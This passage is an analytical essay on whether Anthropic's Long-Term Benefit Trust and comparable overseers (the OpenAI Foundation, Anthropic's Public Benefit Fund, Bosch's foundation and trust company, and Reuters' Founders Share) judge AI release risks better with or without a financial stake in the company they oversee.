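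The trustee still has no equity or share of the profits, and her salary need not change. But if Anthropic's shares fell by a fifth, her charity would lose $16.6 million, a third of its yearly budget, and she might have to close programmes and dismiss people she hired. Most heads of charities would care about that far more than about a few thousand dollars in their own retirement accounts. She has therefore acquired an interest in Anthropic's value that a definition based only on personal wealth would exclude.

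The charity could sell the shares at once, if the terms of the gift and any restrictions on early sales allowed it. That would end its exposure to the share price, but not the trustee's gratitude to the donor or her hope of another gift. If she instead stayed out of decisions that could affect Anthropic's value, she would miss the decisions the trust exists to make, and with only four trustees in office, each absence gives the others more power. For a gift this large, she should probably choose between the stock and her seat on the trust.

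Even small gifts can matter. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) examined the records of 279,669 American doctors. Doctors who had received a single meal from a drug's maker, usually worth less than $20, prescribed that drug more often than doctors who had received none. The increase in the odds ranged from 18% to more than 100%, depending on the drug. Companies may have chosen to feed doctors who already liked their products, so the meals did not necessarily cause all of the difference. Still, few doctors would say that a meal could influence them, and a trustee might be just as confident that a donation to her charity would not influence her.

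The sums that Anthropic's people may give away are far larger. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and that 80% is worth more than $110 billion at the offering price. Anthropic has also said it will put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, separate from the trust, that will donate to philanthropic organisations, among other things. It also has a programme that matches donations. Money on this scale will reach many charities, research institutes and universities, where the trust has usually looked for trustees.

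A ban on stock would not solve this, because the co-founders can also give cash, and a charity may hope for a gift for years before it receives one. The head of a health charity might wonder, without anyone suggesting it, whether a co-founder would remember who had voted to delay his model. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing every gift that the company, its fund or its co-founders make to an organisation a trustee runs. Having an independent committee decide on such gifts would be safer still, as would ruling them out while the trustee is in office and for some time afterwards. But if a trustee runs an excellent malaria programme, either rule might mean that children lose treatment so that she can remain independent.

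### Whether the directors carry it through

Even if the trustees avoid all these difficulties and judge every risk impartially, the directors they elect may have their own reasons for wanting a higher share price.

The trust was meant to balance the mechanisms that push directors towards profit, and in 2023 Anthropic counted pay in shares among them. If Anthropic pays the Class T directors in shares, it gives them part of the financial incentive that it deliberately removed from the trustees.

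A director's stock grant may look too small to matter. If she received $200,000 in stock at the offering price, a 10% fall in the share price would cost her $20,000 and each co-founder about $2 billion. Hastings is a billionaire, and Narasimhan is paid as the chief executive of a large drug company, so neither is likely to need the money.

But a small stake in a fast-growing company can become large. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and, as Kahn notes, at $965 billion in May 2026. Someone who received $200,000 of stock at the first price would have held $2 million to $3 million worth at the second, even after allowing for new shares issued in between. She would also have learned that going along with rapid growth pays well.

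Some evidence suggests that stock-based pay weakens directors' oversight. Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson's *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements* (2008) compared companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that did not. Corrections were more likely at companies that gave more stock options to the directors responsible for checking the accounts. Options can encourage more risk-taking than ordinary shares do, because the holder gains if the share price rises but can't lose more than the option was worth. The companies differed in ways the researchers could not fully control for, so the finding is a reason for concern but doesn't prove that options weaken oversight.

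KSL reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up in late October of Narasimhan and Liddell. The committee is a close equivalent to an audit committee for the company's most dangerous work. This is a point in the trust's favour, since its directors seem to have the most direct responsibility for the problem it was created to solve. It also means that how Anthropic pays these two directors could matter more than the finances of all the trustees together.

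Whom the trustees choose as a director may matter more than how that person is paid. They can look for someone who has stopped a profitable project before and who may well do it again, whatever she owns. KSL also calls Hastings the lead independent director, but "independent" there mainly means independent of management. It does not require him to be indifferent to the share price, so the trustees would need to ask about that separately.

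Nobody can take a Class T seat without the trustees' vote, so the trustees could require candidates to accept cash instead of stock, or to agree to sell any stock they already have. A few good candidates might refuse. Paying four directors in cash would cost very little for a company that raised tens of billions of dollars in November.

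## Foundations funded by shares in the company they oversee

Anthropic gave its trustees no stock. Founders who want a charity to oversee a business commonly give the charity a large part of the shares, which funds its charitable work and prevents a takeover of the company. But the charity then has less to give away whenever it restrains the company. OpenAI put the shares and the votes in one foundation. Anthropic has divided them, giving votes to the trust and shares to a new fund. The German engineering company Robert Bosch GmbH separated them more completely in 1964.

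### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. After the change, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had about 26% of the stock and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. At the end of that year its holdings were worth about $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, ranks the Foundation as the richest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

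The Foundation also has more direct power over safety than Anthropic's trust. Its Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to hold back a model, even if the company's own rules would allow its release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's trustees have no such committee and must rely on four directors to vote as they hope.

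The OpenAI Foundation is much less separate from its company. When the new structure began, all of the Foundation's directors except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. They included Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. If the Foundation wanted to stop OpenAI from doing something, the decision to overrule the company's board would fall mostly to people who sit on that board.

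Those directors also look after the $167 billion but do not own it, so a fall in OpenAI's value need not cost them anything personally. Their position is more like that of the charity head whose organisation receives a large gift of stock. The Foundation's plans include research into curing diseases, and a director who cares about that work might sincerely see a costly delay as a loss to patients. That motive may be harder to resist than greed, because someone who would be ashamed to release a risky model for her own profit might feel virtuous doing it to fund a cancer programme.

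So far the Foundation has given away very little of its wealth. IT之家 reports that it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, and that over the following year it approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months, of which it has paid several hundred million. That $1 billion is only 0.6% of its holdings. Almost everything it hopes to spend is still invested in OpenAI, and it will receive further shares only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The Foundation therefore gains more from very fast growth than it would from its 26% stake alone.

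Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that a special Class N share would leave the OpenAI Foundation in control of OpenAI's board even if it sold its whole 26% stake. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry a financial interest and no vote.) After such a sale, the Foundation would have no stake in OpenAI, a fortune in other investments and the same right to choose directors, which looks better than either company's present arrangement.

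The OpenAI Foundation would find it difficult to sell its shares quickly. They were worth about one and a half times the $93.5 billion that investors paid for stock in Anthropic's record offering, and other investors would wonder what the body that controls OpenAI knew that they did not. The Foundation would also give up any growth it expects in the shares, and a charity that believes AI is about to transform the economy will be reluctant to exchange them for government bonds.

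### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, eight days before it publicly filed for its listing, Anthropic announced a charitable fund of its own, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a way to make large donations to nonprofits or to pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out because of AI. The fund received 846.8 million non-voting Class N shares, 5% of the company as it stood at the end of June. It now has somewhat less than 5%, because Anthropic issued about 1.4 billion new shares in November. At the offering price of $83 a share, the holding was worth about $70 billion.

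Anthropic, like OpenAI, now has a charitable fund made up of its own stock, but it did not give the fund to the trust. The fund is a limited liability company, and Anthropic owns all of it. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with the registration statement, quotes Anthropic as saying that its board "will determine the allocations and distributions" until the board approves a governance structure for the fund. The fund may donate its shares or sell them. Anthropic has promised not to use them for lobbying or political giving, and to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

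While Anthropic owns the fund, it in effect owns 5% of itself, and its accounts do not treat the fund's shares as outstanding. No outside charity can demand the shares, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that Anthropic has not announced a timetable for giving anything away. Other stockholders bear a cost, and someone else benefits, only when the fund parts with the shares. Until then, "charitable money" describes what Anthropic intends to do with them.

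Outsiders may also find it hard to check how the money is spent. The Associated Press reported that LLCs have to disclose less than charitable foundations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Brian Mittendorf, head of the accounting department at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess. Anthropic chose an LLC for its flexibility. That is a fair reason, since an ordinary charity might struggle to send cash to a million unemployed office workers, but the board that runs the company also controls how that flexibility is used.

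#### How the top-ups work

The board may add up to another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund each time the share price reaches a new milestone. The first milestone is $124.50, which is 50% above the offering price. Each later one is 50% above the one before, so the next two are $186.75 and about $280. By Token Runner's calculation, the fund could hold up to roughly 7%, 9% and 11% of the company after these three milestones.

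The stock must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days (nearly six months), so a brief spike is not enough. Its average price over the last ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above the milestone. The announcement referred to increases in the company's value, but the registration statement uses the share price, which is a better test. A company can raise its total value by selling more stock, so a test based on total value could enlarge the fund without any existing share becoming worth more.

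These rules make the fund more sensitive to the share price than an ordinary stockholder. If the price rises from $83 to $124.50, the fund's existing shares become worth about $105 billion. The company has about 18 billion shares, so a full top-up adds some 360 million more, worth another $45 billion. A 50% rise in the price therefore more than doubles the fund, from $70 billion to $150 billion.

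The effect is strongest near a milestone. Suppose the stock has traded at about $128 for most of six months, and the board is about to approve a top-up when it learns that a new model needs more safety tests. If news of the delay lowers the price 5%, to about $122, the fund's existing shares lose about $5 billion, and the fund misses a top-up worth about $44 billion, at least until the price recovers. A director who hoped to spend that money on displaced workers would have an unusually strong incentive to decide that the tests could wait.

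Anthropic compares the top-ups to the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give their executives, and says, "We are instead directing that equity to the public benefit." The comparison also counts against the plan, because companies give executives stock to encourage them to raise the share price. Sending the shares to a good cause removes the motive of personal gain, but the people who control the fund still have more to give away when the price rises.

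#### Whether the trust's directors manage a purse

The trust currently elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the board decides both what the fund gives away and whether to enlarge it. If all four seats are filled and those directors agree, they could presumably decide where $70 billion goes, or refuse to enlarge the fund, without the votes of the three directors whom the co-founders elect. People chosen by a body with no stake in Anthropic therefore manage a fund whose value depends entirely on Anthropic's share price. The fund lost about $20 billion in value between the stock's opening trade on 19 November and the close on 23 November.

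This does not give the trustees themselves a stake. They cannot spend the fund's money, and the board does not have to follow their advice about it.

The fund also doesn't change the directors' incentives as much as its size suggests. They already have to consider the interests of stockholders in a company worth about $1.5 trillion, and the fund is less than a twentieth of that. But it does give people a different argument to make to them. A director who ignores an investor's complaint about profits lost to a delay may pay attention when a colleague says that the same delay will cost unemployed people several billion dollars.

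The arrangement may also be temporary. If the board gives the fund to an independent charity with its own directors, the people who decide on releases will no longer decide on donations. If it gives the fund to the trust, Anthropic will have turned the trust into a foundation funded by shares in the company it oversees, and abandoned the idea of an overseer without a financial stake. The board could also approve a governance structure that leaves itself in charge. Fully separating the fund from oversight of the company seems best, and Bosch has operated with such a separation for more than sixty years.

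### Bosch and the separation of capital from votes

Robert Bosch GmbH makes car parts, power tools and household appliances, and has annual sales of about €90 billion. Its founder died in 1942. In 1964 the executors of his will transferred most of the family's shares to a charitable foundation, now the Robert Bosch Stiftung. They transferred the voting rights attached to those shares to a separate body, now Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG.

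The foundation holds about 94% of Bosch's capital and has no vote. The trust company has about 93% of the votes and almost no capital. The Bosch family has most of what is left of both. The foundation receives dividends and spends them on health, education and other causes, while the trust company chooses the stockholders' representatives on the supervisory board, the body that appoints and oversees Bosch's managers. (German law gives the other half of that board's seats to employees' representatives.)

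Bosch's trust company resembles Anthropic's trust, and Bosch's foundation resembles the Public Benefit Fund. However, Bosch's foundation is a separate organisation with its own leadership, and Bosch's managers have no say in who benefits from a dividend once the foundation has received it. Anthropic's board controls the fund's money as well as the company. The trust company that holds Bosch's votes includes senior figures from Bosch alongside outsiders, whereas Anthropic's trustees are outsiders who work part-time and elect only four of the seven directors.

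Separation also has drawbacks for the charity. The foundation owns nearly all of Bosch, but it has to trust people who get nothing from the dividends to decide how large they should be. It cannot insist on a larger dividend, and Bosch keeps most of its profits to invest in the business. Since the company's shares do not trade on an exchange, the foundation also cannot easily sell them and buy something safer.

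| Body | Votes | Income | Resources | Exposure to the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes OpenAI's directors | Mainly what it can raise from its shares | $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 | Very large, and greater if OpenAI grows tenfold |
| Anthropic's trust | Elects four of Anthropic's seven directors | None from its share | No endowment; Anthropic presumably pays its costs | None through its share |
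| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | None | Mainly sales of its shares | 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price | All its wealth is in Anthropic, and top-ups depend on the share price |
| Robert Bosch Stiftung | None | Dividends from Bosch | About 94% of Bosch's capital | Very large |
| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand | About 93% of the votes at Bosch | Next to none from its holding | A token amount of Bosch's capital | Next to none |

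Bosch's history shows that a company can live for decades with its votes in the hands of people who have almost no claim on its profits. It is not evidence that such people restrain dangerous products. Robert Bosch wanted his company to stay independent and keep supporting charity, and the structure serves those aims. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for failing to supervise its staff properly, after it had supplied engine controls with software that some carmakers used to cheat on diesel emissions. The people with the votes had no large dividend to protect, but this did not lead them to catch the problem in time. (Research on how foundation-owned companies perform in general bears more on whether such owners have any leverage.)

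### Illustration: a delay that costs 5%

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value at its offering price, postpones a new model for two months to finish its safety tests, and its value falls by 5%, or $75 billion. These figures are invented, and investors might react much less to a real delay.

A foundation that owned 26% of the company, as the OpenAI Foundation does of OpenAI, would lose $19.5 billion. The Public Benefit Fund would lose $4.15 on each of its 846.8 million shares, or about $3.5 billion in total. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would lose nothing. At a company with Bosch's structure, the charitable foundation would lose about $70 billion, and the trust company, which has the votes, would lose almost nothing.

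Even at OpenAI's value at the end of 2025, losing five per cent of the Foundation's $140.2 billion in shares would mean losing $7 billion, about 170 times what it gave away that year. Its directors would know that two months of testing had cost their future programmes more than the Foundation has ever spent, though they would not have to cancel any existing grant, because they have hardly begun to spend the money.

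### When an overseer favours delay

Whether such a loss changes the overseer's decision depends on how much good the delay would do and how much the overseer cares about it. A simple rule puts these together. An overseer favours delay when

*w* × *H* > *s* × *L*

Here *H* is the harm to the public that the delay would avoid, measured in dollars and multiplied by its probability. The weight *w* is how much the overseer cares about a dollar of public harm relative to a dollar of its own money. The overseer's stake *s* is the fraction of the company it owns, and *L* is the company's loss from the delay. The rule is deliberately simple and leaves out duties, reputations and everything else that might influence a real person.

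When *L* is $75 billion, each overseer has a different threshold for *H*. The fund's row assumes that the board considers only the fund's money.

| Overseer | Stake, *s* | Harm needed if *w* = 1 | Harm needed if *w* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation with about a quarter of the company | 26% | Above $19.5 billion | Above $78 billion |
| Board acting for the Public Benefit Fund | About 4.7% | Above $3.5 billion | Above $14 billion |
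| The trust | 0 | Any amount above zero | Any amount above zero |

If releasing a model now has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and two more months of tests would remove that danger, then *H* is $10 billion. With *w* equal to 1, the trust and a board thinking of the fund both favour delay, but the foundation favours release. It would favour delay only if it counted each dollar of public harm as nearly two dollars of its own.

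A much worse danger, such as human extinction, would outweigh any plausible shareholding if the foundation believed the risk was real. American government agencies commonly value a prevented death at more than $10 million. At that rate, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody on Earth is an expected harm of at least $80 trillion. The foundation should then favour delay even if it cared about the public several thousand times less than about its own money.

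But this depends on what the foundation believes, and the experiments with auditors and negotiators suggest that an interest in the outcome affects how people read ambiguous evidence. If the foundation's directors persuaded themselves that the chance of extinction was one in a billion, *H* would fall to about $80 million and they would release the model. A stake is therefore dangerous for the largest risks mainly because it may bias the overseer's estimate of *H*, while for moderate risks it can change the decision even when the estimate is right.

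### What happens when the stake is zero

When *s* is zero, the right-hand side of the rule disappears, and the overseer favours delay whenever *w* × *H* is greater than zero. It no longer matters how much the trustees care about the public, as long as they care a little. This is the attraction of the trust's design. A foundation with a quarter of the company needs directors devoted enough to give up billions of dollars of charitable spending, while a trust without a stake can manage with ordinary decent people. (A flat fee for their time would not change the result.)

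If the trustees do not care at all, *w* is zero and they have no reason to act, as the standard critique of such trustees predicts. A trustee who cares only slightly may also do nothing, because opposing management takes effort and makes meetings unpleasant. The simple rule does not account for these deterrents.

The opposite problem, that the size of *L* makes no difference when *s* is zero, is more awkward for the trust's defenders. A trustee who followed the rule would delay a model to avoid $1 million of expected harm even if the delay cost the company $75 billion. Some small risk would remain after two months of tests, so she would ask for two more months, and so on, and the company would never release anything.

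Pension savers as well as rich investors bear *L*, and part of it would have paid for the company's safety research. *L* also omits some harms of delay, such as patients waiting longer for a medicine that the model would have helped to discover. If a less careful rival takes the lead while the company waits, the delay may do the public no good. Someone who counted everybody's dollars equally and accepted $75 billion as the true cost of delay would release the model in the earlier example, because delay would avoid only $10 billion of harm.

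Fried and Reiter worry about this kind of excess, and Ben & Jerry's, which appears in their title, is an example. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed that a largely self-appointing board would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. Several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever in response, and when Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company the next year, the board sued. Much of the cost of the decision fell on stockholders, to whom the board did not answer.

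### The reply that the trust must balance

The natural reply is that the trustees have duties as well as incentives. Anthropic says it created the trust to help ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". Those goals include investors' returns, so the trust's purpose is not to minimise risk. A trustee who ignored a $75 billion loss would be failing at her job, even though none of the money was hers.

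This duty adds a weight *d* for the company's loss to the rule, so an overseer favours delay when *w* × *H* > (*s* + *d*) × *L*. For the trust, *s* is still zero, but the company's loss now counts through *d*. If a trustee counts a dollar of the company's loss the same as a dollar of public harm, *w* and *d* are both 1, and she favours delay only when it avoids more than $75 billion of harm. The threshold for the foundation with a quarter of the company was only $19.5 billion. An overseer with no stake is therefore not necessarily more cautious than one with a large stake. Without a stake, only her duty and her judgment determine how much the company's loss affects her decision.

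On safety questions, OpenAI's directors must give no weight to stockholders' financial interests, which sets *d* at zero for them, but the Foundation that appoints them owns 26% of the stock. Anthropic's overseers must consider investors' financial interests but own no stake in the company. Anthropic's arrangement seems better because people can argue openly, with figures, about a duty to consider a cost, while a stake influences people who may sincerely believe they are ignoring it.

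One weakness of the reply is that nobody has said how large *d* should be. Under "responsibly balances," a trustee could count the company's losses fully, at a tenth of their value, or at almost nothing, and still say she had considered them. Delaware's rules for the directors of public benefit corporations are just as vague. An overseer with a stake at least bears some of the company's losses whether or not she considers them.

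Still, Anthropic's structure guards against too much caution better than against too little, because stockholders have the means and motive to resist needless delays. The trust has also mostly elected experienced executives, who don't look like zealots.

Bosch is also somewhat reassuring. The members of its trust company have almost no claim on the profits, so by the simple rule they should not care whether Bosch makes any. Yet they have overseen a large and competitive business since 1964, presumably because they see its survival as their job and because many of them have spent their careers in industry. The people an overseer recruits, and what they see as their job, can make up for a missing stake. At Anthropic, trustees from business and government are unlikely to ignore *L*, but their backgrounds may also make it easier for them to understand *L* than *H*.

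Giving the trust stock would be a poor way to prevent excessive caution. If Anthropic delays a model and its customers go to Google, the trust's shares lose value, even though much of the lost profit has only moved to Google's stockholders. If the delay means that a useful drug arrives a year late, the people who needed it lose far more than Anthropic does, but their loss would barely affect the share price.

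## Whether an overseer without a stake has weaker leverage

Another common complaint about the trust is that its trustees lack leverage because they own none of Anthropic. People who own a large part of a company can usually make its managers listen. On this view, the trustees could judge every risk perfectly and nobody would have to act on their judgment.

A large stake usually gives its owner a reason to watch the managers, money to pay for help, a right to sue, and some influence with investors and employees. The trust lacks most of these, but owning shares is not always the best way to get them.

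### A reason to watch the managers

A director with a million dollars in a company has a good reason to read the board papers carefully. Bhagat, Carey and Elson (1999) studied large American companies between 1992 and 1996 in *Director ownership, corporate performance, and management turnover*. They found that outside directors, who don't otherwise work for the company, were more likely to replace a struggling company's chief executive if they had more money in its stock. Dismissals are a useful measure of oversight because they are unpleasant and inattentive directors tend to put them off.

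Later research mostly agrees. Bhagat and Tookes (2011), in *Voluntary and mandatory skin in the game*, report that a 2008 study found the same pattern in dismissals. They also found that, among 463 large American companies in 2003 and 481 in 2005, those whose directors held more stock earned more on their assets the following year. FCLTGlobal's *Board Ownership Design*, a checklist for company boards, cites a similar result from more than 2,100 companies worldwide.

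Part of this link may exist because better company results raise the value of directors' holdings. Researchers often measure a director's holding in dollars, so it doubles when the share price doubles, whatever she does on the board. Bhagat and Bolton (2019), in *Corporate governance and firm performance*, tried to deal with this problem in data on American companies from 1998 to 2016. They predicted directors' holdings from the proportion of directors who were themselves serving chief executives, and still found that higher predicted holdings went with better results. But the method relies on the strong assumption that this proportion affects results only through directors' holdings.

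By 2005, 62% of the companies that Bhagat and Tookes examined required directors to own stock. Only the stock that directors held beyond the requirement was associated with better company performance. Bhagat and Tookes think companies may already have been requiring about the right amount, in which case required holdings would show no link to performance. Directors may also buy extra shares because they can see that the company is doing well. Either way, the finding isn't evidence that requiring a trustee to own stock would make her more attentive.

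The bigger problem is that all this research measures a company's performance by its profits or returns. A director who owns stock has a strong reason to dismiss a chief executive who is losing her money. But Anthropic created the trust for cases in which a chief executive might make a great deal of money by risking other people's lives, and in those cases the same director has a reason to leave him alone. Owning stock might make the trustees work harder, but at protecting their returns instead of preventing those risks.

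One of Bhagat and Bolton's findings does favour a stake. Among the hundred largest American financial institutions around the time of the 2008 crisis, those whose directors owned more stock took less risk. But a bank's collapse hurts its stockholders as well as the public, whereas the worst harms from AI could fall mainly on people who own no stock in the company.

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, studies people who are more like the trustees. In Denmark, charitable foundations control several of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The foundations' board members get no share of the profits, yet earlier research had found that such companies did about as well as others. Hansmann and Thomsen compared roughly a hundred Danish companies owned by foundations and found that they did better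 when the foundation's board was more distant from the company's management, for instance because fewer people sat on both the foundation's board and the company's. They suggest that distance helps a foundation's board judge the company as a detached owner would.

This finding is encouraging for the trust, whose trustees don't sit on Anthropic's board, and less so for the OpenAI Foundation, most of whose directors also sit on OpenAI's. But the Danish foundations own large stakes, though their board members don't. It is also a correlation from one small country, and it again concerns profits. The finding shows that people can watch a business closely without a personal share in it, but not that they will watch for dangers that don't affect its accounts.

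The trustees therefore need another reason to pay attention, such as concern about AI or their own reputations. A fee for each meeting attended might also help, since Bhagat and Tookes cite evidence that directors respond to sums as small as $1,000, and such a fee would not depend on the share price. Anthropic could publish the trustees' attendance. A deadline for filling empty board seats would also be easy to set, and might have helped in 2026, when the trust left one empty for months.

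### Money for staff and advisers

A trustee who doubts a safety test may want a specialist to run it again, which is expensive. The OpenAI Foundation can pay for that itself by selling some of its shares, but Anthropic's trustees have to ask the company for the money. The agreement that Morley and colleagues described covers resources as well as information, but the company can refuse an unreasonable expense. If the trustees and Anthropic's management disagreed about whether a test was good enough, management would first decide whether a second test was worth paying for.

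This is a real weakness, but giving the trust stock would be a bad remedy. Suppose the trust needed $20 million a year for a small staff and some outside testers. At 4% interest, $500 million of government bonds would pay for that. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its offering and the private sale alongside it, according to Zinner, so the bonds would cost less than half of 1% of that. If the trust had $500 million of Anthropic shares instead, it would have to sell some to pay its staff, and the price might fall just when the staff had found something wrong.

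Even if the trust had money for outside testers, only Anthropic could give them access to an unreleased model, and someone would still have to know which test to ask for. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who left Anthropic's trust in 2024, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Christiano is also a nonvoting observer on OpenAI's board. The Foundation now has plenty of money and an expert who can advise on how to spend some of it, while Anthropic's trust has neither.

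### The right to sue over the public purpose

Under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders can currently sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against the public's interests only if they together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

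The listing therefore made such a lawsuit far easier to bring. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. In the summer, a co-founder with about 240 million shares owned roughly 1.4% of the company, too little to sue alone. On 20 November, when the stock closed at $88.91, anyone with 22,495 shares, worth about $2 million, could sue.

| Who wants to sue | Holding | Enough under section 367? |
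|---|---|---|
| The trust | One Class T share | Almost certainly not |
| The co-founders' company | One Class F share | Almost certainly not |
| One co-founder | About 240 million Class A shares, worth $21 billion | Yes |
| A thousand small investors acting together | 23 Class A shares each, worth $2.04 million in all | Yes |
| Someone whom Claude has harmed | None | No |

The trust owns one share out of about 18 billion, far less than the 2% needed to sue. The share probably fails the $2 million test too, because the law refers to market value, and the Class T share has no market and entitles its holder to no money. A lawyer might argue that it passes because many people would pay far more than $2 million to choose most of Anthropic's board. The trust could join a group of stockholders who together owned enough to sue, but those stockholders could sue without it.

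An earlier version of section 367 might have given the trust another way to sue. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied the threshold only to derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf, so a holder of one share could at least have tried to argue that she was suing for herself. The legislature later ruled this out by extending the section to "any individual, derivative or any other type of action".

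The trust can still go to court over other matters. According to a textbook on Open Casebook, Delaware sets no minimum holding for derivative suits at ordinary companies, and section 367 adds one only for disputes about the balance between profit and the public. If a director secretly steered an Anthropic contract to her own firm, a single share should be enough for the trust to sue on the company's behalf. The trust could also ask a court to protect its right to elect directors.

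The right to sue that the trust lacks under section 367 is probably not worth much. Directors can easily meet the legal standard. Even if directors without a conflict of interest lose, their failure to strike the balance is not a breach of loyalty or an act of bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. Delaware companies commonly protect directors from paying damages for anything less serious. A successful plaintiff might therefore get an order requiring the board to reconsider, but little or no money.

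The trust also has less need to sue than other stockholders. They go to court when they can't remove the directors, and they have to prove that the directors did something wrong. The trust can generally replace the directors it chose simply because it disagrees with them. The missing right to sue would matter mainly in a dispute with the three directors the trust did not choose, or after stockholders had used an override to take away its powers.

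In that case the trust would need an ally. A charity with $2 million of Anthropic stock could sue, but so could a hedge fund that thought the directors were being too careful. OpenAI also has to deal with public officials, because a charity controls it. The power of OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release comes from an agreement with California's attorney general. No attorney general has a comparable agreement with Anthropic. If Anthropic wanted someone to defend the public in court, a public official would probably be more useful than a trust with a few more shares.

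### Weight with investors and employees

Investors can influence a company by deciding whether to give it more money. Before the listing, according to Zinner, Anthropic could ask Google for another $20 billion, subject to conditions. Google then bought about $10 billion of stock, leaving $10 billion that Anthropic could still request. Google has no vote on Anthropic's directors, but Anthropic will try to avoid displeasing Google if it has a use for that money. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

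Mowshowitz found in the registration statement that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But he put its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than three times what it had after the November sale. Unless the business grows fast enough to pay for these commitments, Anthropic will have to go back to investors, who will be able to ask for concessions in return.

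The trust has no money to withhold, but its directors can vote on whether Anthropic raises money from investors. Under the charter that loops read in October, a simple majority of the board could issue new stock from the authorised total. If that is still the rule and the board is full, the three directors elected by the co-founders cannot approve a sale of new shares without at least one of the trust's four. Those four could refuse to approve a sale until they had seen the safety plans.

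Employees are harder to influence. An overseer who owned stock would gain and lose money with them, but the trustees have no such stake, and most employees have probably never met the trustees. They have to persuade people with good reasons and their reputations, and they would need to earn the staff's confidence before a crisis began.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to dismiss Sam Altman. Three of them, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were independent directors, who according to OpenAI held no equity. The fourth, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had a financial interest. The nonprofit was entitled to any profits left after investors received a capped return. That right might eventually have been very valuable, but it gave the directors no money to use the week of the vote.

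The dismissal worked legally, and Altman lost his job the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but could not vote against the dismissal. The directors said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and added very little over the next few days.

The directors still needed the staff to come to work. Many employees owned rights to OpenAI's future profits, and investors had been about to buy some of those rights at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft then offered jobs to anyone who wanted to follow him, and about nine in ten employees signed a letter threatening to leave. OpenAI had two interim chief executives before the directors agreed to take Altman back.

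Money was only one reason for the revolt. Many employees liked Altman, the directors had given them hardly any explanation, and nobody wanted to stay behind if everyone else left. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust between him and the board rather than concerns about safety. So we can't tell from this episode whether the staff would have rebelled against a carefully explained decision to hold back a dangerous model.

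A larger stake would probably not have saved the directors' decision to fire Altman, because it would not have stopped employees from accepting Microsoft's offer. It would also have given the directors another reason to back down, or not to fire him in the first place. If the nonprofit had already owned 26% of OpenAI, as it did after 2025, its stake would have been worth about $22 billion at the price investors were about to pay, and half of that might have disappeared if the staff had left.

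Employees might have trusted the directors a little more if the directors had owned shares and stood to lose money too. But Sutskever, who did have a financial interest, said he regretted his part in the dismissal and signed the employees' letter. His money may not have decided the matter, since he had helped to found OpenAI eight years earlier and had plenty of other reasons not to want it destroyed. Still, his example does not support the idea that a stake makes an overseer firmer.

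Money outside OpenAI would have been more useful. With a few billion dollars in bonds, the nonprofit could have promised to buy the equity employees had hoped to sell, at the price they expected, which would have removed much of their financial reason to revolt. The directors also didn't have a permanent successor or a convincing explanation ready, though these would have required far less money.

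If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, they would need the same preparation. Employees could see their shares fall on the Nasdaq within minutes. But the listing may make employees slightly less desperate than OpenAI's staff were, because once the restrictions on selling expire, they will not depend on one private deal to sell their shares.

### The Reuters Founders Share

Reuters also used a single share to try to protect its mission. When the news agency listed on the stock market in 1984, it issued one Founders Share to a separate company whose directors, known as trustees, had to protect Reuters' independence and freedom from bias. The share gave them no financial stake in Reuters. Reuters' rules barred anyone from owning 15% or more of its stock, and if somebody tried to take control, the Founders Share could outvote all the other shares together.

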